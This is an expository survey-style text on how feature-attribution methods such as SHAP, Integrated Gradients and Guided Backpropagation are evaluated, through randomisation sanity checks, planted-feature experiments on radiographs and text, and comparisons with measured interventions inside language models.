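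The most common defence is that SHAP explains why an output differs from the average output. Janzing and colleagues think this is especially useful for understanding outliers. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) criticises SHAP in general but accepts its use in narrow settings where the scores have a clear interpretation. But comparing with an average can produce scores that are easy to misinterpret. Suppose f = x₁ + x₂, where x₁ is a tag that appears on 90% of films and x₂ is an independent mark that appears on 10%. On a film with both, the tag scores 0.1 and the mark scores 0.9, although erasing either would lower the output by exactly 1. A hospital that took the 0.1 as the effect of erasing its tag would underestimate that effect by a factor of ten. Janzing and colleagues defend this kind of result because a value close to the average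 explains little of why this film's output is unusual.

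## Randomisation tests of whether attributions depend on the model

If a developer overwrites every weight in the knee network with random numbers, the network loses whatever it had learned about joints and hospital tags, and its grades become meaningless. If the saliency map for a patient's radiograph still looks the same, it can't have been showing what the network learned. In 2018, Adebayo and colleagues turned this reasoning into two tests, which they called sanity checks.

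Several popular methods failed these checks, even though passing requires only that a method's scores depend on the model. That requirement is much weaker than having to predict the effect of changing a feature.

### Random weights and shuffled labels

For the weight test, the tester computes a map with the trained network, replaces some or all of the weights with random numbers, and compares the map with a new one for the same image. Adebayo and colleagues did this in two ways. In cascading randomisation, they randomised one more layer at each step, from the output towards the input, until no learned weights remained. In independent randomisation, they randomised a single layer and kept the learned weights everywhere else, which shows how much the map depends on that layer.

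"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" mainly tested Inception v3, a convolutional classifier trained on ImageNet photographs, whose weights were randomised in 17 stages. It also tested a small convolutional network and a multilayer perceptron, in which every unit connects to every unit in the next layer. These two networks were trained on small images of handwritten digits (MNIST) and items of clothing (Fashion MNIST). The random replacement weights came from a truncated normal distribution, and a uniform distribution gave the same results.

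For the label test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the training labels, so that a picture of a 3 might be labelled 7, and trained each network until it got more than 95% of the shuffled labels right. A network can do this only by memorising the training images, and these networks did no better than guessing on new images. The researchers then compared maps from these networks with maps from networks of the same design trained on the true labels. If a method gives the same map for both, it can't reveal anything about how the images relate to their labels. For the hospital, the equivalent would be to train a second knee network on randomly shuffled diagnoses.

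### Measuring whether two maps match

Adebayo and colleagues inspected the maps by eye and measured their similarity in four ways. Two of the measures were Spearman rank correlations, one using the signed scores and the other their absolute values. A rank correlation sorts the pixels in each map by score and compares the orders. It is 1 if the orders match, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one reverses the other. The other two measures were the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares the brightness, contrast and pattern of small patches, and the correlation between histograms of gradients, which summarise the direction of the edges in each part of a map.

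To find what scores on these scales indicate no similarity, they compared the gradient maps of 50 ImageNet images with random noise. All four average scores were within 0.002 of zero.

### Which methods passed in 2018

| Method | After randomising the weights | After training on shuffled labels |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | The map changed | The map changed substantially |
| Grad-CAM | The map changed | The highlighted areas became more disconnected |
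| Guided Backpropagation | The map hardly changed | The map changed somewhat but still gave positive scores to most of the digit |
| Integrated Gradients, gradient times input | The object's outline remained, but the signs changed | The same |

Guided Grad-CAM, which builds on Guided Backpropagation, also failed. SmoothGrad changed substantially in both tests, although *Trustworthy Machine Learning*, a 2023 textbook, notes that its map turned into the output of a noisy edge detector rather than pure noise. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) counts only two of the tested methods as fully passing.

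In an example close to the hospital's case, Adebayo and colleagues took an Inception v4 network trained to estimate children's bone age from hand radiographs and computed a Guided Backpropagation map for one radiograph. They then gave the network random weights and computed the map again. The two maps were virtually indistinguishable. A radiologist who saw the bones neatly outlined in the first map might conclude that the network was using them, but the untrained network produced virtually the same outline.

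The results for Integrated Gradients and gradient times input depend on whether the reader uses the signs of the scores. In the Inception v3 experiment, the shape of a bird remained visible after several stages of randomisation, and the absolute rank correlation, the SSIM and the histogram measure all reflected that similarity. The signed rank correlation, however, fell to about zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomised. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2022) reports that Sundararajan and Taly replied to the original work by showing that Integrated Gradients passes if the comparison uses signed scores. That defence holds for an engineer who works with the signed scores, but it doesn't help a clinician looking at a single-colour heat map, which usually shows only how large each score is.

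### Why a random network can give a convincing map

Adebayo and colleagues compared the maps with the output of an edge detector, which marks sharp changes in brightness. An edge detector needs no network or training, yet its output looked very similar to some saliency maps, especially those from Guided Backpropagation and its variants. Printed letters consist almost entirely of sharp edges, so an edge detector would highlight the hospital tag on every film, whether or not the knee network used it. It would also highlight the outline of the joint, which a viewer who expected the network to use the joint could easily take as confirmation.

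Part of the explanation is that convolution alone can produce edges. Take a network with a single layer, where a filter slides along a row of pixels and the output is the sum of the resulting ReLU units. Give the filter arbitrary weights, so that each unit computes

ReLU(2 · left neighbour − pixel − 0.5 · right neighbour).

Here are the gradients around a boundary between a dark area and a bright one, with both areas continuing beyond the table:

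| Pixel | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Gradient | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1.5 | −0.5 | 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

In the flat areas, every unit is on and every pixel has a gradient of 2 − 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. At the boundary, the units centred on pixels 4 and 5 switch off, which changes the gradients of pixels 3 to 6. The edge therefore appears in the gradients even though the filter has learned nothing. Adebayo and colleagues derive the same result for a two-dimensional image and suggest that something similar may happen in networks with many layers. This can't be the full explanation, because plain gradients passed the tests on deep networks.

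Methods that multiply the gradient by the input have an additional problem. The product keeps the shape of the input even if the gradient is random. Suppose four bone pixels have a brightness of 10 and the background has a brightness of 0:

| Pixel | Brightness | Gradient, trained | Gradient, random | Score, trained | Score, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bone 1 | 10 | 1 | 1 | 10 | 10 |
| Bone 2 | 10 | 1 | −1 | 10 | −10 |
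| Bone 3 | 10 | −1 | 1 | −10 | 10 |
| Bone 4 | 10 | −1 | −1 | −10 | −10 |
| Background | 0 | Any | Any | 0 | 0 |

The signed scores of the two networks have a correlation of 0, while their absolute scores have a correlation of 1. A viewer who sees only the size of each score will see the same bone in both maps. Integrated Gradients and gradient times input showed this pattern in the experiments.

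Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps with Image and Text Classification*, measured how much of the similarity comes from the multiplication. They ran Integrated Gradients on an Inception network with and without the factor xᵢ − xᵢ′, the distance from the baseline. Without the factor, the maps looked random from the third stage of randomisation onwards, and their SSIM with the original map was almost half that of the full method. They recommend comparing the two versions to see how much of a map is just the image, though the version without the factor is no longer complete, so its scores don't add up to the change in output.

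### How modified backpropagation copies the input

Guided Backpropagation doesn't multiply by the input, so its failure needs a different explanation. Adebayo and colleagues cite a 2018 proof by Nie, Zhang and Patel that, under certain conditions, the method's maps don't depend on which random weights a network has. The method appears to partly reconstruct the input.

A network with one hidden layer shows how this can happen. Let

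f(x) = Σₖ aₖ · ReLU(wₖ · x),

where all the weights are random and have an average of zero. The ordinary gradient is the sum of aₖwₖ over the units that are on. A unit is on only if wₖ · x is positive, meaning that its weights point in roughly the same direction as the image. If the weights come from a normal distribution, the average of wₖ over those units is therefore proportional to x itself.

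With ordinary backpropagation, about half of the aₖ are negative, so the copies of x cancel and leave noise. Guided Backpropagation discards the negative aₖ, so the remaining copies of x all have the same sign and add up to a recognisable version of the image. New random weights give a different sum with the same average, so the map looks the same. Convolution makes the copy clearer because each filter covers only a small patch, and a small patch needs fewer filters than a whole image to average out the noise.

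Kokhlikyan and colleagues refer readers to Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2020) on why methods that modify the gradient fail. Another mechanism affects rules that pass only positive contributions back through the network. Such a rule multiplies the signal at each layer by a matrix with no negative entries, and repeating this tends to turn different starting signals towards the same direction. For example, if every layer turns a signal (p, q) into (2p + q, p + 2q), starting signals of (1, 0) for "severe" and (0, 1) for "healthy" become (41, 40) and (40, 41) after four layers. The maps for opposite diagnoses are then nearly identical. Randomising the layers above these four changes only the starting signal, so it barely affects the map.

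### Were the original images too easy?

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, objected that a good method could fail a randomisation test because of the images used. An MNIST image shows one digit on an empty background. The correct map for a trained network highlights the digit, but a random network may also respond mostly to the digit, since the image contains nothing else. The maps would then match even if the attribution method worked perfectly. Many ImageNet photographs could cause the same problem because they show a single centred object.

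Yona and Greenfeld therefore built tasks in which a trained network should ignore something that a random network would respond to. In one task, each image contained a digit and sometimes a rectangle or an empty circle. They trained one network to name the digit and another to identify the added shape, both to 99% accuracy. In another task, each image paired two small photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only one of them, in this case the espresso, determined the label. They fine-tuned a ResNet-18 on these pairs until its test accuracy was about 77%.

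In the examples shown, Guided Backpropagation and plain gradients both highlighted the object that determined the label. The maps for the random networks were visibly different, and for the photograph pairs they covered both pictures. Guided Backpropagation therefore passes this modified test. This result doesn't contradict the theory of input reconstruction, which concerns random weights, because training can make a network's early layers suppress the irrelevant object.

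Yona and Greenfeld describe the problem as confounding, because the task determines both the trained network and the test images. But the trained and random networks receive the same image, so it seems simpler to say that images with a single object give the test little power. Their evidence is also limited, consisting mainly of example maps compared by eye. It shows that Guided Backpropagation maps can depend on what a network has learned, but not that they do so for the network and images a hospital cares about, and the bone-age comparison suggests they may not. A hospital should therefore run the test on the actual network, with films that include something the network ought to ignore.

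### Noise passes the test

Binder and colleagues raised a different objection, about methods that pass. An attribution method that ignores the network and returns fresh random noise every time would get a near-perfect result by the usual measures, because its map changes completely whenever the weights are randomised.

They prove a version of this for SSIM. One factor in the index for a pair of patches A and B is

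(2σ_AB + C₂) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C₂),

where σ_AB is the covariance of the scores in the two patches, σ_A² and σ_B² are their variances, and C₂ is a small constant. For noise, the expected covariance is zero, which leaves only C₂ on top. With variances of 0.05 and C₂ = 0.0009, the factor is about 0.009. Among maps whose covariance isn't negative, an uninformative map with zero covariance gives the lowest expected similarity.

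This matters for real methods because gradients in deep ReLU networks vary so rapidly from one input to the next that they resemble noise, an effect called gradient shattering. Gradient maps may therefore do well on the test partly because they are noisy. Randomisation can also make the attribution calculation less accurate. When Kokhlikyan and colleagues randomised Inception, the infidelity of Integrated Gradients, a measure of how badly the scores predict changes in the output, rose from 2.8 to over 12 million at one stage. They suggest that the network had become less smooth, which made the approximation of the integral worse. Some of the change in an Integrated Gradients map after randomisation could therefore be numerical error.

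### What ought to survive randomisation

Binder and colleagues also argue that randomising only the top layers should leave part of a faithful map unchanged. If the early layers of the knee network discard the tag, no set of weights in the later layers can make the output respond to it. A correct map must then give the tag no attribution both before and after randomisation, which makes the two maps more alike.

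Strong activations also tend to keep their influence after randomisation. Suppose two groups of the same number of units connect to a unit in the next layer through random normal weights, and the activations in one group are at least ten times as large as those in the other. If the strong group's total contribution is positive, Binder and colleagues' theorem implies that the weak group's contribution will match or exceed it at most about 3% of the time. An image region that strongly activates the retained layers will therefore usually dominate the output, whatever the new weights are.

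Some networks also have skip connections, which carry a signal around a layer unchanged. When Binder and colleagues randomised one late layer in a ResNet-34, the network's scores for the 1,000 ImageNet classes remained clearly correlated with the original scores, because much of the signal had gone around the random layer. The attribution map also hardly changed, which was the right result because the network's behaviour hadn't changed much.

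A tester can partly answer this objection by measuring changes in the outputs as well as the maps. The objection is also much weaker when every layer is randomised, since no learned features remain for a faithful map to show. The bone-age network had completely random weights, so Binder and colleagues' arguments about retained layers don't explain why its map stayed the same.

They also found that attribution methods rank differently on the randomisation test than on a test that blurs parts of the image. In each of 1,000 ImageNet images, they blurred the 30 highest-scoring patches one after another and measured how much the network's prediction weakened. Guided Backpropagation and several versions of layer-wise relevance propagation did substantially better than plain gradients, gradient times input and Integrated Gradients. Layer-wise relevance propagation passes the output back through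 the network and divides it among the units at each layer.

This is a reason not to treat Guided Backpropagation maps as meaningless. However, blurring changes detailed areas far more than flat ones, so a method that simply marks edges would probably do well here too. A comparison with an edge detector would have been useful. Binder and colleagues point out that the blurred images are partly implausible inputs, and that the measurements vary with the kind of patch used.

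They accept the principle behind the sanity checks and recommend using the similarity score only to decide whether randomisation affects the map. If two methods pass, the one whose map changes more isn't necessarily better.

### Revised tests

*Sanity Checks Revisited* (Hedström et al., 2023) proposed two changes to the weight test, and *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2024) describes them at greater length. One of them, the Smooth version, averages the maps for many slightly altered copies of the input before comparing the trained network with the randomised one. This reduces the advantage of noisy methods. But averaging plain gradients over noisy copies is what SmoothGrad does, so a user who may have chosen plain gradients is testing SmoothGrad instead.

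The Efficient version randomises the whole network and uses entropy to measure whether the map becomes more complex, rather than comparing the maps pixel by pixel. Entropy is low when most pixels have nearly the same score and high when the scores are spread evenly over many values. A map in which 95% of the pixels have one value and 5% have another has an entropy of about 0.29 bits, while a map with scores spread evenly over 16 values has an entropy of 4 bits. Entropy should rise after randomisation because a map of a trained network should be fairly simple, while a map of a random network should look disordered. A method that returns noise in both cases shows no rise in entropy and gets no credit.

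Hedström et al. report that both versions make the test more reliable. The Efficient version still assumes that a map of a random network should have high entropy. An almost blank map would also be reasonable for a network that has learned nothing, but its entropy would be low.

*A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (Gupta and Arora, 2019) introduced a method whose maps become almost blank when the model is randomised. It computes gradient times input for every class and keeps a pixel only if the predicted class has the highest positive score or the lowest negative score there. If the gradients are random and there are 1,000 classes, it keeps only about one pixel in 500. In tests on VGG-19, an ImageNet classifier, randomising any layer made the map almost blank. The method passes the original randomisation test convincingly but would presumably do badly on the Efficient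 version.

### Object detectors, embeddings and text

Later studies applied the weight test to models other than image classifiers. Padmanabhan, Plöger and colleagues (2023), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors*, used three detectors, which draw a box around each object as well as naming it. They tested Guided Backpropagation, Integrated Gradients and the SmoothGrad version of each on 15 images, and scored the change in each map on six visual criteria. The highest possible score was 7:

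| Detector | Guided Backpropagation, plain and smoothed | Integrated Gradients, plain and smoothed |
|---|---|---|
| EfficientDet-D0 | 7 | 7 |
| SSD | 5 | 5 |
| Faster R-CNN | 1 | 5 |

Padmanabhan and colleagues conclude that the result depends more on the detector than on the attribution method. EfficientDet got its score because it has no ReLU units, so the special rule in Guided Backpropagation never applies and the method gives ordinary gradients. Randomising Faster R-CNN produced a checkerboard pattern that came from the network's design, and the repeated pattern raised the SSIM.

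Padmanabhan and colleagues used a loose criterion for passing. When discussing particular maps, they say that Faster R-CNN fails, but they also count every method as passing because each map changed in some way. The test used 15 images and a score based on visual judgement, so its results are best treated as a warning that a method's result on one network may not hold for another.

*Explainable embeddings with Distance Explainer* (2025) applied the randomisation test to a method that explains embeddings, the lists of numbers that a network uses to represent inputs. In a comparison between a bee and a fly, the researchers measured the correlation between the original map and the map from the randomised model. When they randomised the layers cumulatively, the correlation stayed between −0.18 and 0.30, whether they started at the top or the bottom. When they randomised layers one at a time,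 it was about 0.1 for three of the layers but 0.92 for the fourth. The paper treats the overall result as good evidence that the maps depend on the model. The 0.92 could mean that the method is insensitive to that layer, or that the layer hardly affects the embedding. Measuring the change in the embedding would help distinguish these explanations.

Text gave different results from images in an experiment by Kokhlikyan and colleagues. They fine-tuned BERT, a transformer language model, to classify sentences as positive or negative. After they randomised its layers, the median similarity between the old and new Integrated Gradients scores was close to zero, with or without the multiplication by the input. BERT represents each word by hundreds of numbers, and a word's score is the sum of the scores for those numbers. Positive and negative scores cancel in the sum, and the numbers don't form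 an outline that a reader could recognise, so multiplying by the input left no visible trace of it in a sentence's scores, even though it preserved the bird in a photograph.

That result dates from 2021 and concerns a model that assigns one label to a sentence, so a pass on BERT is not enough to trust Integrated Gradients on a model that writes text. Such a model is also harder to test, because it produces gibberish once its weights are random. The tester can explain either the new output or the probability the random model gives to the original words, but only the second option compares two explanations of the same output.

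### What follows from a fail or a pass

A method that clearly fails the test isn't evidence of what a particular network learned. If the hospital randomises every layer of its knee network, confirms that the grades have changed, and still gets the same map, it can't use that map to argue that the network relies on the joint or ignores the tag. The comparison should use maps in the form that people will see, because Integrated Gradients can fail when its scores are shown as a one-colour picture but pass when they are compared as a list of signed numbers. Similar maps don't count as a failure if only a few layers are random or if the outputs have barely changed.

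Failing a randomisation test disqualifies an attribution map only as evidence of which features the model uses. A map that follows edges could still help someone find printed marks on a film, as an edge detector could. The hospital would then need a counterfactual input test to check whether the network responds to those marks.

Passing a randomisation test shows only that the map depends on the weights in some way. A faulty program that always returned the gradient map for the wrong diagnosis would pass, because that map also changes when the weights change. *Visual Explanations via Iterated Integrated Attributions* (2023) therefore claims too much when it presents its randomisation results as a further evaluation of a new method's "soundness and validity". Passing also doesn't help much when methods disagree. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six attribution methods on four tasks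 in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5.

An attribution method can pass the randomisation tests and be implemented correctly, yet still miss the feature the hospital is looking for. Plain gradients did well in both 2018 tests, but they give a score of zero to a tag whose effect is saturated, even if erasing the tag would change the diagnosis. A counterfactual input test that erases the tag would detect that change. It doesn't need a separate check of whether its result depends on the model, because the result consists of the model's own outputs.

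## Experiments in which the features a model uses are known

The sanity checks show whether an attribution depends on the network's weights, but not whether it would reveal that the network uses the hospital tag. To test that, an experimenter can plant the tag in the training data, confirm that the trained network depends on it, and check whether the attributions highlight it.

Experimenters can be more certain which features a model uses when the data is more artificial. *AttributionLab* (2023) uses a fully synthetic setting for this reason, but acknowledges that this setting may seem primitive compared with real datasets and the networks trained on them. Other experimenters add an artificial feature to real photographs, radiographs or sentences. This is closer to ordinary use, but the network may also use features that the experimenter didn't add.

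### A tag, stripes and a blurred background

In a 2022 study, Adebayo and colleagues planted three features in images: a hospital tag reading "MGH", vertical stripes, and a blurred background. The tasks were sorting hand radiographs into five age groups, grading arthritis on knee radiographs, and naming dog breeds. The researchers added each feature to the images of only one class, such as pre-puberty for the hand radiographs.

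The researchers confirmed that the networks depended on the tag by measuring the spurious score, which is the share of images that a network reclassifies into the tagged class when the tester adds the tag. They counted networks scoring above 0.85 as reliant on the tag and those scoring below 0.1 as normal.

The researchers then computed maps with gradient saliency, SmoothGrad, Integrated Gradients and Guided Backpropagation, and measured how closely pairs of maps matched:

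| Measure | This map | Compared with | Better if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known signal | Reliant network, tagged image | A map that marks only the tag | High |
| Unknown signal | Reliant network, untagged image | Normal network, untagged image | Low |
| False alarm | Normal network, tagged image | Reliant network, tagged image | Low |
| False alarm, tag only | Normal network, tagged image | A map that marks only the tag | Low |

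The unknown-signal measure covers the case of an engineer who has no tagged films to look at. If the reliant network's maps look like a normal network's, she can't tell from them that anything is wrong.

The comparison uses SSIM, the structural similarity index from the randomisation tests. By the study's rule of thumb, 0.2 to 0.4 is weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 is moderate, and anything above 0.75 is high. These are the averages for the tag:

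| Task and measure | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients | Guided Backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand: known signal | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Hand: unknown signal | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |
| Hand: false alarm | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.68 |
| Hand: false alarm, tag only | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| Knee: known signal | 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.47 | 0.76 |
| Knee: unknown signal | 0.32 | 0.33 | 0.35 | 0.66 |
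| Knee: false alarm | 0.46 | 0.47 | 0.45 | 0.69 |
| Knee: false alarm, tag only | 0.42 | 0.48 | 0.41 | 0.63 |
| Dogs: known signal | 0.71 | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.88 |
| Dogs: unknown signal | 0.42 | 0.41 | 0.39 | 0.64 |
| Dogs: false alarm | 0.59 | 0.64 | 0.68 | 0.73 |
| Dogs: false alarm, tag only | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.77 | 0.81 |

Maps from networks that relied on the tag did mark it on tagged images, and Guided Backpropagation marked it best, despite its failures in the randomisation tests. But an auditor needs a map that looks different when the network ignores the tag, so the known-signal rows should be well above the tag-only rows, and most are not. The largest difference is 0.21, for Integrated Gradients on hands, and the difference for SmoothGrad on knees is 0.01. On the dog photographs, gradient maps matched the tag-only map slightly better when the network ignored the tag (0.76) than when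 it relied on it (0.71). A map that marks the tag is therefore weak evidence that the network uses it.

Adebayo and colleagues conclude from the unknown-signal results that the maps don't reveal a tag nobody knows about. That fits Guided Backpropagation, but the other three methods score between 0.32 and 0.42, which is only weak similarity on the study's scale, so the reliant and normal networks produced rather different maps even without a tag in the image. It is unclear whether reliance on the tag caused the difference, because two normal networks trained from different random starts might differ just as much, and the published scores don't include that comparison.

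Blur was much harder to find, with known-signal scores of 0.13 to 0.35 across all methods and tasks. (Another table in the study's appendix gives 0.49 to 0.92 for what appears to be the same comparison on hands, with no explanation for the discrepancy.) A low score makes sense for blur, since a heat map shows where the network responds but not which property it responds to. A network could also detect a blurred background at its boundary with the sharp object, which would count as a mistake when compared with the expected map.

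### What 200 people made of the explanations

Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, to judge dog-breed classifiers. The researchers randomly split the participants into two groups and warned only one about possible spurious signals. Participants rated whether they would recommend each model for deployment, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely).

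Some participants saw SmoothGrad maps. Others saw the results of TCAV, which measures how sensitive a class score is to a concept the user names, or the training images with the most influence on the prediction. A control group saw only predictions. The median ratings were:

| Explanation | Normal model, unwarned | Normal model, warned | Spurious model, unwarned | Spurious model, warned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
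| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

The study concludes that no explanation led unwarned participants to reject the spurious model, and that only TCAV led warned participants to do so. Explanations did make unwarned participants less confident in the spurious model. They gave it a median rating of 3 with any of the explanations and 4 without one. The study marks this difference as statistically significant, but a hospital couldn't rely on a rating of 3 to stop the use of a faulty network.

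The warning did not change the SmoothGrad medians. It helped only with TCAV, which tests for a concept that someone has already named. Medians on a five-point scale are coarse, and a low rating doesn't prove that the participant had noticed the planted feature.

### One kind of evidence grades the other

The spurious score is itself a counterfactual input test, so the experiment uses one kind of evidence to evaluate the other. This is reasonable, since feature reliance means that changing the feature changes the output. The edit is also unusually clean, because the same program added the tags to the training images. But the edit can put a tag on an older child's hand, a combination the network never saw in training.

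However, a high spurious score shows that the tag is *sufficient* to change the class, not that the network uses nothing else. Suppose a network predicts "pre-puberty" whenever a film contains either the tag or small bones. Its spurious score is 100%, but erasing the tag from a real pre-puberty film doesn't change the prediction, because the bones are still there. A faithful map of that film might highlight both, and it would score worse on the known-signal measure for highlighting the bones.

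The score also covers only the three features the researchers named. Every network they call normal could be using the scanner's border and still score below 0.1. The failure of attributions to reveal an unknown tag therefore doesn't mean counterfactual tests are better at discovering one.

A reviewer may have better odds than the unknown-signal measure suggests, because her films may include tagged ones. If 5% of the hospital's films carry the tag, 20 randomly chosen films have a 64% chance of including at least one, and 50 films have a 92% chance. She then has to notice the patch. Adebayo and colleagues add that she has to compute the map for the class the tag predicts. Software that divides images into candidate concepts isolated the tag in only 25% of the examples they tested, and it was ineffective for stripes and blur.

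### Networks that must use the planted feature

Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, found a way to rule out the network that uses both the tag and the bones. They make the original content useless for predicting the label. In a task with two classes, they keep each image's label with probability r and flip it otherwise, then plant a feature that matches the new label. A network that ignores the planted feature can expect an accuracy of at most

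max(r, 1 − r).

With r = 0.5 that is 50%, so a network that gets 95% of a reasonably large test set right must be using the planted feature.

Zhou and colleagues developed this partly because earlier experiments had assumed too much about which features a model used. One experiment paired dogs and birds with different backgrounds and assumed that a correct attribution map would highlight only the background. Zhou and colleagues trained a network on the same data and found that it could also classify the images from the animal alone. An earlier benchmark, *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance* (Yang, 2019), had found that some attribution methods are more likely than others to credit unimportant features. Zhou and colleagues object to its expected answers on similar grounds.

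Zhou and colleagues count a feature's absence as something a network can use. If one class has a watermark at the top of the image and the other has one at the bottom, a network can recognise the second class from the empty top edge. A map that highlights the empty edge is then correct, so they accept attribution anywhere that any class's planted feature could appear.

For the main experiment, they trained 100 ResNet-34 networks to distinguish pairs of similar bird species with randomly reassigned labels. Each network had one planted change to detect: blur, brightness, hue, pixel noise or a watermark. About 70% of the networks exceeded 95% accuracy. For these, they measured the share of attribution that fell in the permitted region R,

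share = Σ_{i in R} |sᵢ| / Σ_i |sᵢ|,

where sᵢ is the score of pixel i. It should be close to 1, since nothing else in the image predicts the label.

None of the five methods (gradient saliency, SmoothGrad, Grad-CAM, LIME and SHAP) achieved this consistently. SHAP did best, placing an average of 69% of its attribution in regions that covered an average of 40% of the image. A random map would put about 40% there, so SHAP was roughly halfway between random and correct. These networks are from 2021, but the design rules out the most obvious explanation for a map that highlights the bird, which is that the network might really be using it.

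### Planted words

A sentence classifier can use a shortcut too. In *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021) cite film-review classifiers that largely ignored the rest of a review if it contained a rating such as "7 / 10". They used made-up words to plant three kinds of shortcut. In the simplest, a single word indicated the label. In another, the word indicated the label only if a second special word was also present. In the last, the order of two words indicated the label.

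To confirm that the models used the shortcut, Bastings and colleagues trained a BERT transformer and an older recurrent network on data with the shortcut, and trained another model of each type on the original data. They then tested all of them on sentences where the shortcut determined the label. The models trained with the shortcut scored at least 99.7%. Those trained without it scored 50%, so nothing else in the sentences revealed the labels. Training with the shortcut lowered accuracy on ordinary text by at most 0.6 points on average, so these models had also learned the real task.

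If a model has learned to rely on planted words, a good attribution method should rank those words at the top. Some of the most popular configurations did poorly even with simple shortcuts, while a method that others had judged too simplistic worked very well for BERT. Details that reports often omit could have a significant effect, such as whether the software explains the probability or the raw score behind it, which baseline it uses, and how it combines the hundreds of numbers that represent a word into one.

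The methods can disagree widely on an ordinary film review. In one example, a version of gradient saliency gave the word "eastwood" the highest score in the sentence, gradient times input and LIME gave it the lowest, and Integrated Gradients gave it one in the middle. A developer who suspected that the model's predictions depended on names in the reviews could find evidence for or against this. Bastings and colleagues recommend planting the kind of shortcut one is worried about and choosing a method that finds it. This is sensible, but a method that finds a planted word may still miss a subtler pattern.

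### Maps that a classifier can read and people can't

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) replied to Adebayo and colleagues in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, arguing that SSIM scores are hard to interpret. In a toy example, an ideal map that perfectly highlighted a planted stripe got a known-signal score of 1.000, while a map of pure noise got 0.965. Such a small gap is a serious problem for the measure, and a reason to rely more on differences between rows in the earlier table than on any single value.

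They propose training a classifier to look at a map and say whether it came from a reliant network or a normal one. An accuracy of 0.5 means that the classifier found nothing useful. For each planted feature they trained 100 reliant and 100 normal networks, used the maps from 70 of each to train the classifier, and tested it on the maps from the other 30 of each. The images came from two collections of simple computer-generated shapes. The accuracies for Integrated Gradients were:

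| Planted feature | dSprites | 3dshapes |
|---|---|---|
| Small square | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| Stripe | 0.83 | 1.00 |
| Noise over the whole image | 0.72 | 0.99 |

The maps contain a lot of information about whether a network relies on the planted feature. On 3dshapes, the classifier was almost perfect even on maps of images that lacked the feature and came from an unaffected class. Cardozo and colleagues say that a person would see no obvious sign of reliance in those maps.

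This supports a narrower conclusion than the one in the paper's subtitle, that some explanations may be effective for detecting *unknown* spurious correlations. The classifier learned from 140 networks that the researchers had already labelled as reliant or normal for one particular feature. To use this method, a hospital would have to suspect the tag, train a similar collection of networks with and without it, and then classify the maps of its own network. Adding the tag to some films and running the network would take far less work. The result does show that the maps Adebayo and colleagues' participants saw contained relevant information, and that better tools might extract more of it.

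### Attributions against measured interventions inside models

In all these experiments, the researchers know which features the model uses because they planted them. Three studies from 2026 instead take trained models and measure the effect of changing each internal part, one at a time. They then check whether attribution scores rank the parts in the same order as the measured effects.

Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026), in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, studied GPT-2 Small, an early language model. They obtained 32,768 features from one layer using a sparse autoencoder, a second network that represents a model's internal activity as a list of features, only a few of which are active at once. They trained small classifiers, called probes, to predict from these features whether a film review was positive, and used SHAP to explain the probes' predictions.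 Then they increased each of 116 features in turn and measured how much GPT-2's preference for "wonderful" over "awful" as the next word changed.

The rank correlation between the size of a feature's SHAP score and the size of its effect was 0.26 for a linear probe and 0.28 for a small neural network. The sign of a SHAP score did not reliably predict the direction of the effect. For the neural-network probe, SHAP, Integrated Gradients and a version of gradient times input agreed with one another much more closely (correlations of 0.42 to 0.80) than with the measured effects. Agreement between attribution methods is therefore poor evidence that any of them is right.

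The low correlations may overstate how badly SHAP did, because SHAP explained the probe while the intervention measured GPT-2's own output, and a feature could affect one but not the other.

Xie and Al-Moubayed also edited 100 sentences by adding a clause that expressed a sentiment or deleting the sentence's only sentiment word. When the edit added sentiment, SHAP had a 79% chance of ranking a changed feature above an unchanged one. This fell to 52%, close to guessing, when the edit removed sentiment.

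Integrated Gradients did better in *Interpreting Model Reasoning Through Behavioral Counterfactuals* (Im, Oldfield and colleagues, 2026), which studied how a user's suggestion, such as "I think the author is in the wrong", affects a language model's reasoning about an ethical dilemma. The researchers trained an add-on module to edit the model's internal activity at every token (a word or piece of a word), so that the model would behave as if someone had added or removed the suggestion. They scored each edit with Integrated Gradients, then cancelled edits one at a time.

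The median rank correlation between attribution scores and measured effects was 0.58 for Gemma-4-E4B-it and 0.68 for DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B. Using only the size of the edit gave correlations of 0.36 and 0.53, so the attribution scores did better than edit size, though by less for the DeepSeek model. Each correlation covers only ten edits, the five with the largest scores and five chosen at random, and this selection makes a high correlation easier to get. A score that ranked the five largest effects above the five smallest, but ordered each group at random, would average about 0.76.

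Im and colleagues used the attributions to choose where to intervene next. The scores pointed to the question itself and to filler such as line breaks and punctuation. Replacing the original model's activity at those places with its activity under the other prompt recovered 16% and 19% of the suggestion's effect on the output in the two models, several times as much as doing so at random places.

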